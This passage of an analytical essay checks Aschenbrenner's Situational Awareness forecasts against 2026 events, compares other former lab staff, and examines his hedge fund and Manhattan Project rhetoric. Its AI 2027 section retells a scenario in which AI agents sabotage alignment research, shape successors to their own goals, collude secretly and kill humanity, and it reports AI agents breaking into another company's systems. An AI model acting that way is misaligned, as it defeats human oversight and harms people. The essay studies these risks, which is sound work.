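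Congress was considering a smaller plan. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, a bipartisan draft bill that appeared days after the executive order would have made large developers write safety plans and report serious incidents. It would have given the federal centre that tests AI models $100 million a year for three years, and blocked state laws on AI development for the same period. Even if Aschenbrenner's "trillions" meant only one trillion dollars, that would be more than 3,000 times the centre's $300 million total.

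### From the July break-in to the December audits

Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations of AI to change minds in Washington, and in July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The government's next large step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was still a set of voluntary commitments on AI, which Trump and the leading companies signed on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check.

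Aschenbrenner's joke about voluntary agreements seems apt, since a company that has seen the government pull a competitor's models off the market has a strong incentive to sign one. But the government uses auditors to supervise private companies, and it would have little need for them if it were about to merge those companies into its own project.

A request from the National Security Agency (NSA) resembled The Project more closely. In early December, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with it. In their joint statement of 5 December about the weaknesses their models had found, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause. A small team doing secret research alongside an intelligence agency is very much what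 Aschenbrenner described, but this team would cover only one subject, and the public does not know how far the companies agreed.

The mood in Washington is harder to judge, but the government seems more undecided than frightened. Aschenbrenner wrote that the mood would become "somber" around 2026/27, and that officials would start asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Some officials were asking this by 2026, and several senators had proposed that federal agencies study nationalisation. But in September the president called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence.

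### The political scorecard

Dubach checked the essay's political forecasts against events up to May 2026 and found no merger, no trillions of dollars from Congress, no coordinated coalition of democracies and no use of the Defense Production Act to start a project. Seven months later, officials were far more involved with the labs, but none of these things had happened.

| What Aschenbrenner predicted | Early December 2026 |
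|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations of AI | Yes, mainly in hacking and cryptography |
| A sombre mood in Washington by 2026/27 | Partly; officials disagreed, and the president changed his tone |
| Labs working as defence contractors | Partly; contracts existed but were small beside the labs' other income |
| Government control over the technology | Partly; officials could delay or block a release but did not direct research |
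| A merger of the leading labs | No; the labs were still competing |
| Trillions of dollars from Congress | No |
| The core researchers at a secure site | No; the NSA's reported request covered only cryptography |
| A coalition of democracies building AGI together | No |

The forecast of government spending is the clearest miss so far. Eos reports that federal agencies have committed just over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for using AI in science, which is about 0.5% of $1 trillion. One reason is that private investors paid for the clusters. Aschenbrenner forecast that investment quite accurately, but did not conclude that it would give Congress less reason to pay.

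The prediction of a coalition has held up no better. According to Dubach, the administration made separate commercial deals with other countries and used its partners for leverage. The Gulf states that bought chips are also not democracies.

Aschenbrenner has been more accurate about what would alarm officials than about what they would do. He assumes, by analogy with Covid, that a frightened government will take the largest measure available, but in 2026 the government used contracts, export controls and requests, which cost less and were easier to reverse. Those measures may be enough while the main danger comes from models that companies sell. They would do much less about a company that kept its best model to itself and used it to automate research, so an intelligence explosion inside a lab could still push the government towards something like The Project.

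His forecast runs until the end of 2028, and governments can change course quickly. But for the strict version to come true, the current government would have to start merging companies that it now wants to audit separately. It would also need a secure site, which could take years to build. The clearest early sign would be an order giving a government project first claim on the country's AI chips, because private labs could not keep up without them.

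## Other former lab staff with similar dates and different advice

Several of Aschenbrenner's colleagues at OpenAI also thought AGI could arrive within a few years, and at least one was just as alarmed by the company's security. None of them concluded that the United States should race China to build AGI, so his advice does not follow from his timeline alone.

### A letter from thirteen employees

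On 4 June 2024, the day the essays appeared, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking the leading AI companies to let their staff speak openly about danger. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously. The signatories wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, allow public criticism that reveals no trade secrets, and create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

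The letter gives no date for AGI and does not mention China. The signatories thought that AI beyond human control might cause human extinction, but they blamed the companies' financial incentives rather than a foreign rival. Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’* quotes a developer's complaint that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be there first". Like Aschenbrenner, the signatories did not trust the companies' governance to fix this. He expected the state to take control of the technology, while they asked only that officials and the public learn what the companies knew.

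An anonymous channel might have helped Aschenbrenner himself when he raised his security concerns.

### Kokotajlo's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had already published a forecast in *AI Timelines* (2023), where he and the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years, which pointed to 2027. Cotra's was 13 years and Erdil's was 40, although each forecaster had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Their test is close to the stricter of Aschenbrenner's two definitions of AGI, so Kokotajlo's forecast was at least as bold as Aschenbrenner's.

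In June 2024 Kokotajlo told The New York Times that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) attributes an estimate of up to 70% to the whole group, but the group's letter contains no such figure. Someone who believes both of Kokotajlo's numbers has little reason to hurry toward AGI, unless a rival's AGI would be even more dangerous.

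### Saunders before the Senate

William Saunders, another signatory, had worked on the Superalignment team, as Aschenbrenner had, and resigned in February 2024. That September he told a Senate subcommittee that a company could plausibly build AGI "in as little as three years". *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) uses OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Three years was the early end of his range, not necessarily his best guess. He was impressed by o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had announced a few days before. OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international computing contest to winning a gold medal, a better result than his own after years of training at school.

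Saunders also testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen GPT-4. This sworn testimony from a member of the same team supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about security, though it doesn't show why OpenAI fired him. Saunders warned that "foreign adversaries" would want to steal AGI, but he did not name China in his statement.

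He called for regulation that would have outside experts test models before and after release and share the results, create an independent body to oversee the companies, and give whistleblowers legal protection. Under his proposals, the companies would go on building AGI. If his earliest date was right, Congress had three years to create the oversight body and make it work.

Another witness, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies competition between the United States and China, said that many people in the labs expected AGI in 10 or 20 years and some in one to three (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). She did not know who was right, so she recommended measures that would be useful either way, such as outside audits and more technical expertise in government.

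### Brundage on racing China

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on readiness for AGI until he left in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that neither the world nor any frontier lab was ready for it. He gave no date for AGI because he thought the term implied too sharp a line, but he expected that within a few years at most, dozens of companies would have systems capable of causing a catastrophe. He had once argued that exact dates mattered little because many good policies would be the same anyway. He changed his mind because most politicians act only when a problem seems urgent, and like Aschenbrenner, he cited Covid as an example.

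Brundage disagreed with Aschenbrenner most directly about China. He listed racing a competing country as fast as possible among the "especially bad" proposals for handling international competition. He thought a race would encourage both sides to cut corners on safety and would raise the risk of an attack on Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from. He thought Western countries would very likely stay well ahead. But he thought autocracies had enough chips and enough room to improve their algorithms to build very sophisticated systems of their own, so a Western lead would not remove the danger.

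Later evidence supports the second of these judgements better than the first, since the American lead in 2026 was only a matter of months.

Brundage wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and the office that enforces chip export controls. He wanted regulators to use their existing powers, because there was little time to set up new institutions. In the longer run, he was interested in giving several countries a veto over very large uses of computing power. He admitted this might be hard to put into practice, and he left open what governments should do if a treaty with China proved impossible. That is a large gap, because Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting to win first is the difficulty of a treaty.

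Mind Matters quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who expected China to be the next major issue to divide people in debates about AI, with Aschenbrenner, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei on one side and Brundage on the other. The division was clear by January 2025, when DeepSeek's reasoning model alarmed investors. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman found the new competition "invigorating". In the same week Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the race to AGI a risky gamble.

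### The story in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how a race between the United States and China might go. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and threw out many drafts. Of the five authors, only Kokotajlo had worked at a frontier lab.

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and DeepCent, its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is six months behind. China's leader then starts to nationalise AI research. Over the next year the best Chinese researchers join a single group under DeepCent, and more than 80% of China's new chips go to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power station. In this scenario China merges its companies because it cannot outbuild the United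 States, which Aschenbrenner had expected it to do.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of its algorithmic research. Chinese spies have been in the company for years. Kokotajlo and colleagues link here to Aschenbrenner's chapter on security. The model's weights are harder to steal than algorithmic secrets because they fill several terabytes, and Chinese leaders expect to get only one chance. In February China steals the weights by copying pieces of them from many servers at once. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little damage because DeepCent has cut its site off from outside networks.

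The American government gradually takes control of OpenBrain. The Pentagon starts contracting with the company in late 2026. A few months later the president's advisers argue that nationalising it would ruin what makes it productive, so the president only adds security terms to its contract. After the theft, military and intelligence staff join its security team. By May 2027 employees need clearances, and the company fires or sidelines some foreigners and people who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will leak. Locking down a lab could therefore remove the people most likely to object to a dangerous model, which is a serious drawback of Aschenbrenner's security plan.

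In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. Algorithmic progress is about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI. But training has rewarded Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at tasks, and for honesty only where researchers could check it, so its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain intended. Researchers find circumstantial evidence that it is sabotaging their alignment work. DeepCent is only two months behind. At the speeds in the story, OpenBrain makes four to eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, but its leaders still think stopping is too risky.

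An employee leaks the researchers' warning, and the public is furious. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of executives and officials, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### Two endings, two votes apart

In the first ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China falls three months behind and offers large concessions for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning. Both countries then give their AI systems control of weapons and factories. The two systems negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves their own interests, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

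In the second ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and trains a weaker model that has to reason in readable English. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the American lead disappears. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. It pulls ahead again and builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's superintelligence, which has goals of its own, betrays the Communist Party in a secret deal.

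Aschenbrenner could cite the second ending in his favour, because a merger under government control gives the United States the margin it needs for safety. Even so, the outcome depends heavily on luck: the new alignment methods work within months, China does not attack, and a committee of 10 to 20 people with almost unlimited power uses it fairly well. When some researchers beg for more time before trusting the superintelligence, OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is too close.

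The first ending contradicts him more directly. He expects a country with a comfortable lead to be willing to slow down, while Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the leader to become less willing to stop as its lead grows. In their story, the United States beats China in the race but then loses control of the AI it built.

A scenario cannot prove that this would happen. Agent-4's hidden goals are an assumption, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the researchers might well have missed them. The account of the committee's choice is more persuasive because it requires only ambiguous evidence, a close rival and people who would lose power by slowing down.

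By December 2026 readers could check the early chapters. The scenario's training run of 10²⁷ operations in late 2025 was close to the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced the following April. The scenario's six-month lag for China was within the range testers measured in 2026. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, credits the team in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* with predicting that coding agents would take over quickly in early 2026. But there was no sign that China had nationalised its AI companies or gathered its chips at one site. This miss is important because in the story that site protects DeepCent from sabotage and lets it make good use of the stolen model.

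### The most likely year and the median

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accuracy. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then added the slowdown ending to show how people might stay in control from the same starting point. They think the committee should vote to slow down, but they reject many of the other decisions in both endings.

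Many readers also took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30%, and the median falls in 2029. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, says the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median must therefore have moved later before they published.

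The dates then moved again. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports a forecast of autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. In January 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published a correction of what they called common misunderstandings. According to Longterm Wiki, it shows that their medians changed gradually. They also changed their public forecasting model to display Kokotajlo's assumptions by default instead of Lifland's, because the earlier setting had confused people. Some of the apparent delay may therefore have come from reporters comparing one author's dates with another's.

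### What Kokotajlo's group recommends

The AI Futures Project published its advice, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes a world in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, and researchers use the decade to work on alignment. AI still changes the economy enormously, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. The 2030 date is part of a story and may not be anyone's median forecast, but it suggests that the group still expected superintelligence fairly soon.

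Aschenbrenner called this kind of treaty fanciful. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, agrees with him about the stakes. In its summary of the earlier scenario, the group writes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive military advantage, and that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. Aschenbrenner thinks such a large advantage would make any treaty unstable, while the group thinks it gives the country that is behind a strong reason to want one.

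### Which premises they reject

| | Timeline | Threat most feared | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AGI by about 2027 | China getting superintelligence first | A government project with a healthy lead |
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | None given | Companies hiding dangers | Protection for staff who speak out |
| Saunders | AGI plausible by late 2027 | Companies missing dangerous abilities | Outside testing and an independent overseer |
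| Brundage | Dangerous systems within a few years | Countries cutting corners or going to war | Regulation and cooperation with China |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2027 the most likely year, since revised | Loss of control over superintelligence | A verified slowdown with China |

Kokotajlo and colleagues accept more of Aschenbrenner's premises than the others do, including an early date for AGI, a fast intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage for the leader. They reject his claim that a lead makes safety possible, because they expect the leader to keep racing. Brundage also rejects that claim, and he seems to doubt that a lead would be decisive, since a country that could disarm its rivals would not need their cooperation.

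Saunders agrees with Aschenbrenner about the early date and the danger of theft, but he does not agree that the state has to take over the labs. The other signatories could sign the letter without rejecting any of the six premises, because people who disagree about China can still agree that employees should be free to report dangers.

By September 2026, people still working at the labs were also asking for outside restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. Executives and researchers increasingly thought no company could safely slow the race alone, and wanted governments, competitors and outside institutions to restrain everyone. Aschenbrenner had also argued that companies would not stop by themselves. He disagrees with Brundage and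 Kokotajlo about whether the United States should seek an agreement with China before or after winning the race.

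## How far insider status and a financial stake bear on the forecast

Former lab staff who forecast similar dates for AGI reached very different conclusions, so having worked at a lab does not by itself make Aschenbrenner right about a race. He still appeals to insider status in the closing part of Situational Awareness, where he asks readers to consider that he and his circle in San Francisco might be right because they are the people who "invented and built this technology". He also stood to gain if investors agreed with him, because he was launching an investment firm on the day he published the essays. The firm became a hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund that invests for rich clients and institutions, often with borrowed money). How much either fact should change a reader's mind depends on which of his claims the reader is judging.

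### What an insider might know

Aschenbrenner's claim that only a few hundred people had situational awareness in 2024 is partly circular, because those few hundred are roughly the people who shared his view. Their agreement with one another therefore adds little to his case. Plenty of people at the labs disagreed with him, including the many who, Helen Toner told the Senate, expected AGI in 10 or 20 years. He needs a reason to think his few hundred can forecast better than these colleagues, such as private facts, better judgement, or knowledge of the companies' plans.

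He offers hardly any private facts, which fits his statement that he drew on public information and gossip. When he told Patel how many chips had trained GPT-4, he cited a rumour from SemiAnalysis, a trade publication, although he had worked at OpenAI, which trained the model. For a planned $100 billion cluster he cited a news report. Confidentiality probably explains this, but it means readers can't tell how much he knew. An insider who knows which rumours are true can repeat only those, which would make his gossip more reliable than an outsider's. He makes his boldest claim to inside knowledge at the end of the essay, where he says he can "basically tell you" which cluster will train AGI and when companies will build it. Readers can't check this claim because he doesn't name the cluster.

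Insiders' opinions carried the most weight on whether a shortage of training data would stall progress, because trend lines were no longer much help there. Aschenbrenner reported rumours that every lab was betting heavily on ways round the shortage, and quoted Dario Amodei's guess that it would "not be a blocker". He also argued that there ought to be a way to train models more like students, who read a few pages of a mathematics textbook, try some problems, fail and try again until the idea makes sense, whereas a language model skims the book at great speed. He told Patel that this would take between six months and three years, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months later. The insiders were right, but it is hard to say whether they had good judgement or private knowledge. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI only two months before he published, and he may have heard about the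 work there.

Insiders know most about their own companies' plans. Aschenbrenner wrote that "every six months another zero is added to the boardroom plans" for new clusters. Companies decide how many chips to order, so knowing the people who place the orders helps in forecasting investment. Aschenbrenner's investment forecasts were among his best, but his friends could tell him much less about what Congress or the Politburo would do. Dubach likewise finds the dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner thinks he probably knows, directly or through one other person, everyone who could plausibly run The Project, but those people would not decide whether to create it.

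### Who joins a lab and who stays

People who expect AGI soon have a strong reason to work at a company trying to build it, and people who think the idea is nonsense will mostly work elsewhere. Employees who stop expecting AGI soon are more likely to leave, and those who stay work among colleagues who still expect it. A survey of lab staff would therefore find early forecasts for AGI even if the evidence for them was poor.

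The essay also came out of a small circle. Patel said he had learned much of what he knew about AI over dinners with Aschenbrenner, the researcher Sholto Douglas and a couple of others, where they worked out what he should ask guests such as Amodei. Douglas had been Aschenbrenner's roommate, and Aschenbrenner thanks both Douglas and Patel in the essay.

Friends who learn from one another tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters. If 300 people independently estimated when AGI would arrive, their errors would largely cancel out. But if the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, averaging n estimates is only as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 300 people, that is fewer than ten independent estimates when r is 0.1 and about two when r is 0.5.

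Aschenbrenner replies that these people "trusted the trendlines" and so correctly predicted the advances of recent years. His best example is MATH, a set of hard problems from high-school competitions. GPT-3 solved about 5% of them in 2021. By June 2022 the best score was about 50%, above the top of the range that professional forecasters had predicted the previous August, and the median machine-learning researcher had been even more pessimistic than the forecasters. Aschenbrenner also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam by 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later.

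These examples show that sceptics were wrong. They are weaker evidence that a particular group was right, because Aschenbrenner does not list who predicted what in advance, and it is easy to pick out the optimists after an optimistic forecast comes true. The researchers who misjudged MATH were experts too. Still, people who expected fast progress made better forecasts than people who didn't, and this has mostly remained true since 2024. That is a good reason to take insiders seriously on how quickly models will improve, but Aschenbrenner cites no comparable record on wars, treaties or nationalisation.

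The sceptics may also have a selection problem. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) discusses a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham, who sorts forecasts of AI's economic impact into those of "AI insiders" and those of economists and like-minded institutions. The two groups have disagreed for years, and they remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. The article suggests that their disagreement may come more from their starting beliefs than from anything they believe about AI. If so, sceptical economists' forecasts need as much checking as those of lab researchers.

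### How the essay reached investors

Patel's long interview with Aschenbrenner helped spread the essay. Patel called him a friend and named the new firm's backers in his opening remarks, and part of the conversation was about launching the fund. Patel asked some hard questions, such as where a model would find training data for taking part in a video call, but he and Aschenbrenner took early AGI for granted in much of the discussion. The AI commentator Zvi largely did the same in his response, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, because those parts of the interview were about what AGI would lead to. The geopolitical argument therefore reached many people who had not first examined the technical one.

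Fortune reports that founders and investors shared the essay as urgently as they would a promising deal, and that people in government read it too. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune that his first reaction was "Oh man, another one". After reading it, he called it one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read.

The essay's message suited investors particularly well. Aschenbrenner announced it on his website with the words "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". He told Patel that if the market priced in AGI tomorrow, an investor could perhaps make 100 times their money. Investors can profit from a forecast only while most of the market doubts it, so his claim that a few hundred people understood AI was also a reason to give one of them money to invest. He mentions in the essay that he had made a large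 bet on Nvidia with borrowed money in early 2023.

### From $225 million to $45 billion, then a collapse

The fund, Situational Awareness, says it was founded in September 2024 and expects AI to be the main driver of world market returns over the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, puts its initial backing at roughly $225 million. The backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, and it grew to more than $1.5 billion.

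Aschenbrenner's hedge fund mostly invested in companies that supply AI labs. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes the fund's bets on electricity and on Bitcoin miners, some of which were converting their sites to AI. According to The Free Press, the fund also invested in chipmakers and data-centre builders, and bet against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, which Aschenbrenner expected AI to ruin.

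Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund grew to $45 billion and borrowed three to four times its capital. In July 2026 chip shares fell, rivals bet against the fund's holdings, and its banks demanded more security for their loans. The fund had to sell nearly all its publicly traded shares, reportedly to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. If a fund's holdings are worth four times its capital, a 17% fall in the holdings wipes out about two thirds of that capital.

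Dina reports that the fund lost 67% in July and 65% after fees in the third quarter, but was up 88.5% for the year to the end of September. These figures are consistent with the 439% return that Stanciuc mentions, if that was the gain for the first half of the year. In that case, an investor who put in $100 in January would have had $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September. An investor who put in $100 at the end of June would have had $35 at the end of September.

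Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and betting against shares, and he is hiring a chief risk officer. In November he promised his investors, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," using "existential risk" to mean a threat to the fund's survival.

### What the returns can show

None of the fund's reported investments was a direct bet that China would steal a model, that Congress would create The Project, or that a lead in superintelligence would decide a war. They made money when companies spent more on chips and electricity, which could happen in an ordinary technology boom. Suppose a reader thought Aschenbrenner's whole forecast had a 20% chance of being right, and that the fund had a 60% chance of large gains if the forecast was right and a 40% chance if AI was merely a profitable industry. Large gains should then raise the reader's estimate to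 about 27%.

The fund's investment in Intel had more to do with politics. In early 2025 it disclosed options on about $459 million of Intel shares, which rose that summer after the US government invested in the company and Nvidia took a $5 billion stake. A government stake in a chipmaker fits Aschenbrenner's general expectation that the state will get involved, but it is much less than a government AGI project. Fortune notes that some observers wondered whether he had been skilful or lucky.

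Stanciuc argues that bad risk management ruined the fund and that its underlying idea may well be correct. That is fair, because a fund can run out of money in a month even if its forecast for the next decade is right. But borrowing also multiplied the earlier gains, so anyone who attributes the loss to bad risk management should not treat the gains as proof of foresight.

The collapse is better evidence of how Aschenbrenner handles uncertainty. The Free Press describes his approach as "going full Kelly", by which it means seeking the highest possible return regardless of the risk of loss. The Kelly formula gives the size of bet that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. For shares, that size, as a multiple of the investor's capital, is the expected annual return above the cost of borrowing divided by the variance of the returns. If AI shares have a volatility of 40% a year, their variance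 is 0.16, and the formula supports holding four times one's capital in them only if their expected return exceeds the cost of borrowing by 64 percentage points a year. Few investors could be sure of such a return. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that his error bars were very large, but he later invested as if they were small. This is probably a reason to discount his tone of certainty more than his arithmetic.

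Press coverage in 2026 treated the argument as still open after the collapse. In the New Yorker, Stephen Witt credited the essay with several accurate predictions. In December, The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presented Aschenbrenner's November letter to investors as a summary of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged.

### Who gains from talk of a race

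A spokesperson for the fund told Fortune in 2025 that Aschenbrenner had almost all his wealth in it. His friend Douglas, by then a researcher at Anthropic, described him as putting his money where his mouth is. The investment is good evidence that Aschenbrenner is sincere, but it also gives him a strong reason to want other people to believe him. Some former colleagues disapproved of raising money on fears of AI or encouraging a race with China, even where they agreed with his arguments.

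His financial interests do not always match his advice. Trillions of dollars from Congress for chips and electricity would have helped the suppliers he owned until July 2026. But by November he was betting on Anthropic, whose shareholders could easily lose money in a government takeover. He also has a personal connection to the company. Avital Balwit, whom he was about to marry when the fund collapsed, was Amodei's chief of staff.

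Talk of a race can also help technology companies that had nothing to do with the essay. If China will win unless American labs go as fast as they can, any rule that slows those labs seems to help China. Companies can also use the fear of losing to ask for power stations, quick permits and military contracts. Rendall and colleagues noted that much of the lobbying about a race comes from companies that benefit from it.

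The essay is an awkward example of such lobbying, because Aschenbrenner wants the labs to pay for very strict security, refuse money from the Gulf and eventually give up control to the government. But a company can repeat his warning about China and ignore the rest. Aaronson expected people who want to speed up AI at all costs to use the essay this way, whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. Interests also differ within the industry, since strict export controls help labs that compete with Chinese models but reduce Nvidia's sales.

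A motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false. A drug company profits when doctors believe its drug works, and the drug may well work, but regulators still ask for trials. Aschenbrenner's dates have a similar independent check, because Kokotajlo and Saunders publicly criticised OpenAI and still thought AGI could come within about three years. Early dates are therefore not simply a way to sell shares. His claim that China will commit to a race has much less support from people with nothing to gain. Brundage, who knew the labs just as well, thought racing China was an especially bad idea, and by late 2026 there was still no visible Chinese crash programme.

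## How Manhattan Project language spread in Washington

Within eighteen months of the essay, a congressional commission, the energy secretary and the White House had all compared an American AI programme to the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner had expected officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed such a project, so the talk came early. His forecast may have been good, or his essay may have helped to start the talk, which would make it weaker evidence that governments consider such projects unprompted. Public evidence of his influence is limited. Officials had used the comparison before he wrote, little connects most of the later documents with him, and most of them proposed something much smaller than The Project.

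### What would count as influence

A citation is the clearest sign that one document influenced another. *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Gladstone AI report, cites the essay, so that link is not in doubt. An official's account of reading a document is nearly as strong evidence if a decision followed. Shared wording is evidence only if the words are unusual. Timing alone proves very little, because ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a presidential election also changed how officials talked about AI.

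Officials may also have learned from the same people Aschenbrenner did. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that while in office he had met the leaders of all the frontier labs, as well as investors, academics and sceptics. Someone with those contacts could reach several of Aschenbrenner's conclusions without reading his essay.

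In the same interview Sullivan said he had read *AI 2027*, shared it "extremely broadly" and called people to ask how right it was. Some technologists told him it was credible, and others thought it less so. His is an unusually clear account of a document reaching a senior figure, but he had left office before the scenario appeared, so it could not have changed his decisions there.

The evidence about Aschenbrenner's readers is vaguer. Goldman (2025), in a Fortune profile, reports that policymakers and national security officials circulated his essay and that he was talking privately with policymakers, but she names none of them. Scott Aaronson told her he had sensed that "some general or national security person" would read the essay and conclude that it required action. Some officials probably did, but it is hard to say which decisions the essay changed.

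Goldman suggests that Aschenbrenner wanted to write the AI era's equivalent of the Long Telegram, the 1946 cable in which the diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet Union. Kennan's influence is much easier to trace than Aschenbrenner's. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, distributed the cable to senior officers, and Kennan was soon running the State Department's policy planning staff. He later complained that officials had turned his advice into a mainly military policy.

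### The analogy before June 2024

People had been comparing AI to the atomic bomb project for years. In 2019 Sam Altman told a New York Times reporter that OpenAI, a private company, aspired to the scale of the Manhattan Project.

In 2020 the Future of Defense Task Force, a bipartisan group of eight House members, also proposed the Manhattan Project as a model for winning the AI race. According to MeriTalk, the first two of the task force's 14 recommendations were about AI. The task force wanted the United States to lead in inventing and using AI while "establishing the standards for its public and private use". It called for making AI in general a national priority, but not for building AGI.

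*America's Superintelligence Project* says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence "for years", and that Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea into the mainstream. This is the impression of people who had talked to many others in the field, so it is worth something, but the paper does not trace how the idea spread from one person to another.

Because the phrase was already in use, its appearance in a later document is only weak evidence of where the writer got it. Aschenbrenner's version had more unusual parts, such as the merger of the labs, the secure site and the lead to be used for safety. A government document that combined several of these would be fairly good evidence of his influence, even without a citation.

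### The draft order of July 2024

About six weeks after the essay, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate, were drafting an executive order. The order would have started a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and required an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". It would also have created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure AI systems against foreign adversaries.

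Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank led by former Trump officials, had been involved in the work. The institute's spokeswoman said the document did not represent its official position. Trump's campaign replied with an old statement that policy was official only if it came from Trump or an authorised campaign member.

The draft's series of projects would have sent money to many military programmes, whereas Aschenbrenner imagined one effort to build one technology. The Washington Post noted that companies such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale, which already had Pentagon contracts, would probably benefit, and that some of their executives supported Trump. The draft's proposal to secure AI systems overlaps with Aschenbrenner's worry about theft, but he wanted a government chain of command over the labs, while the draft left the evaluation of models to industry-led agencies.

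The newspaper's account mentions neither AGI nor the essay. In the draft, "Manhattan Project" meant more military spending and fewer rules. The only link to Aschenbrenner is that his essay came out six weeks earlier. Someone could have read it and borrowed the phrase in that time, but the phrase was already familiar, and the rest of the draft looks like what defence technology companies ordinarily want.

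### Ivanka Trump's endorsement

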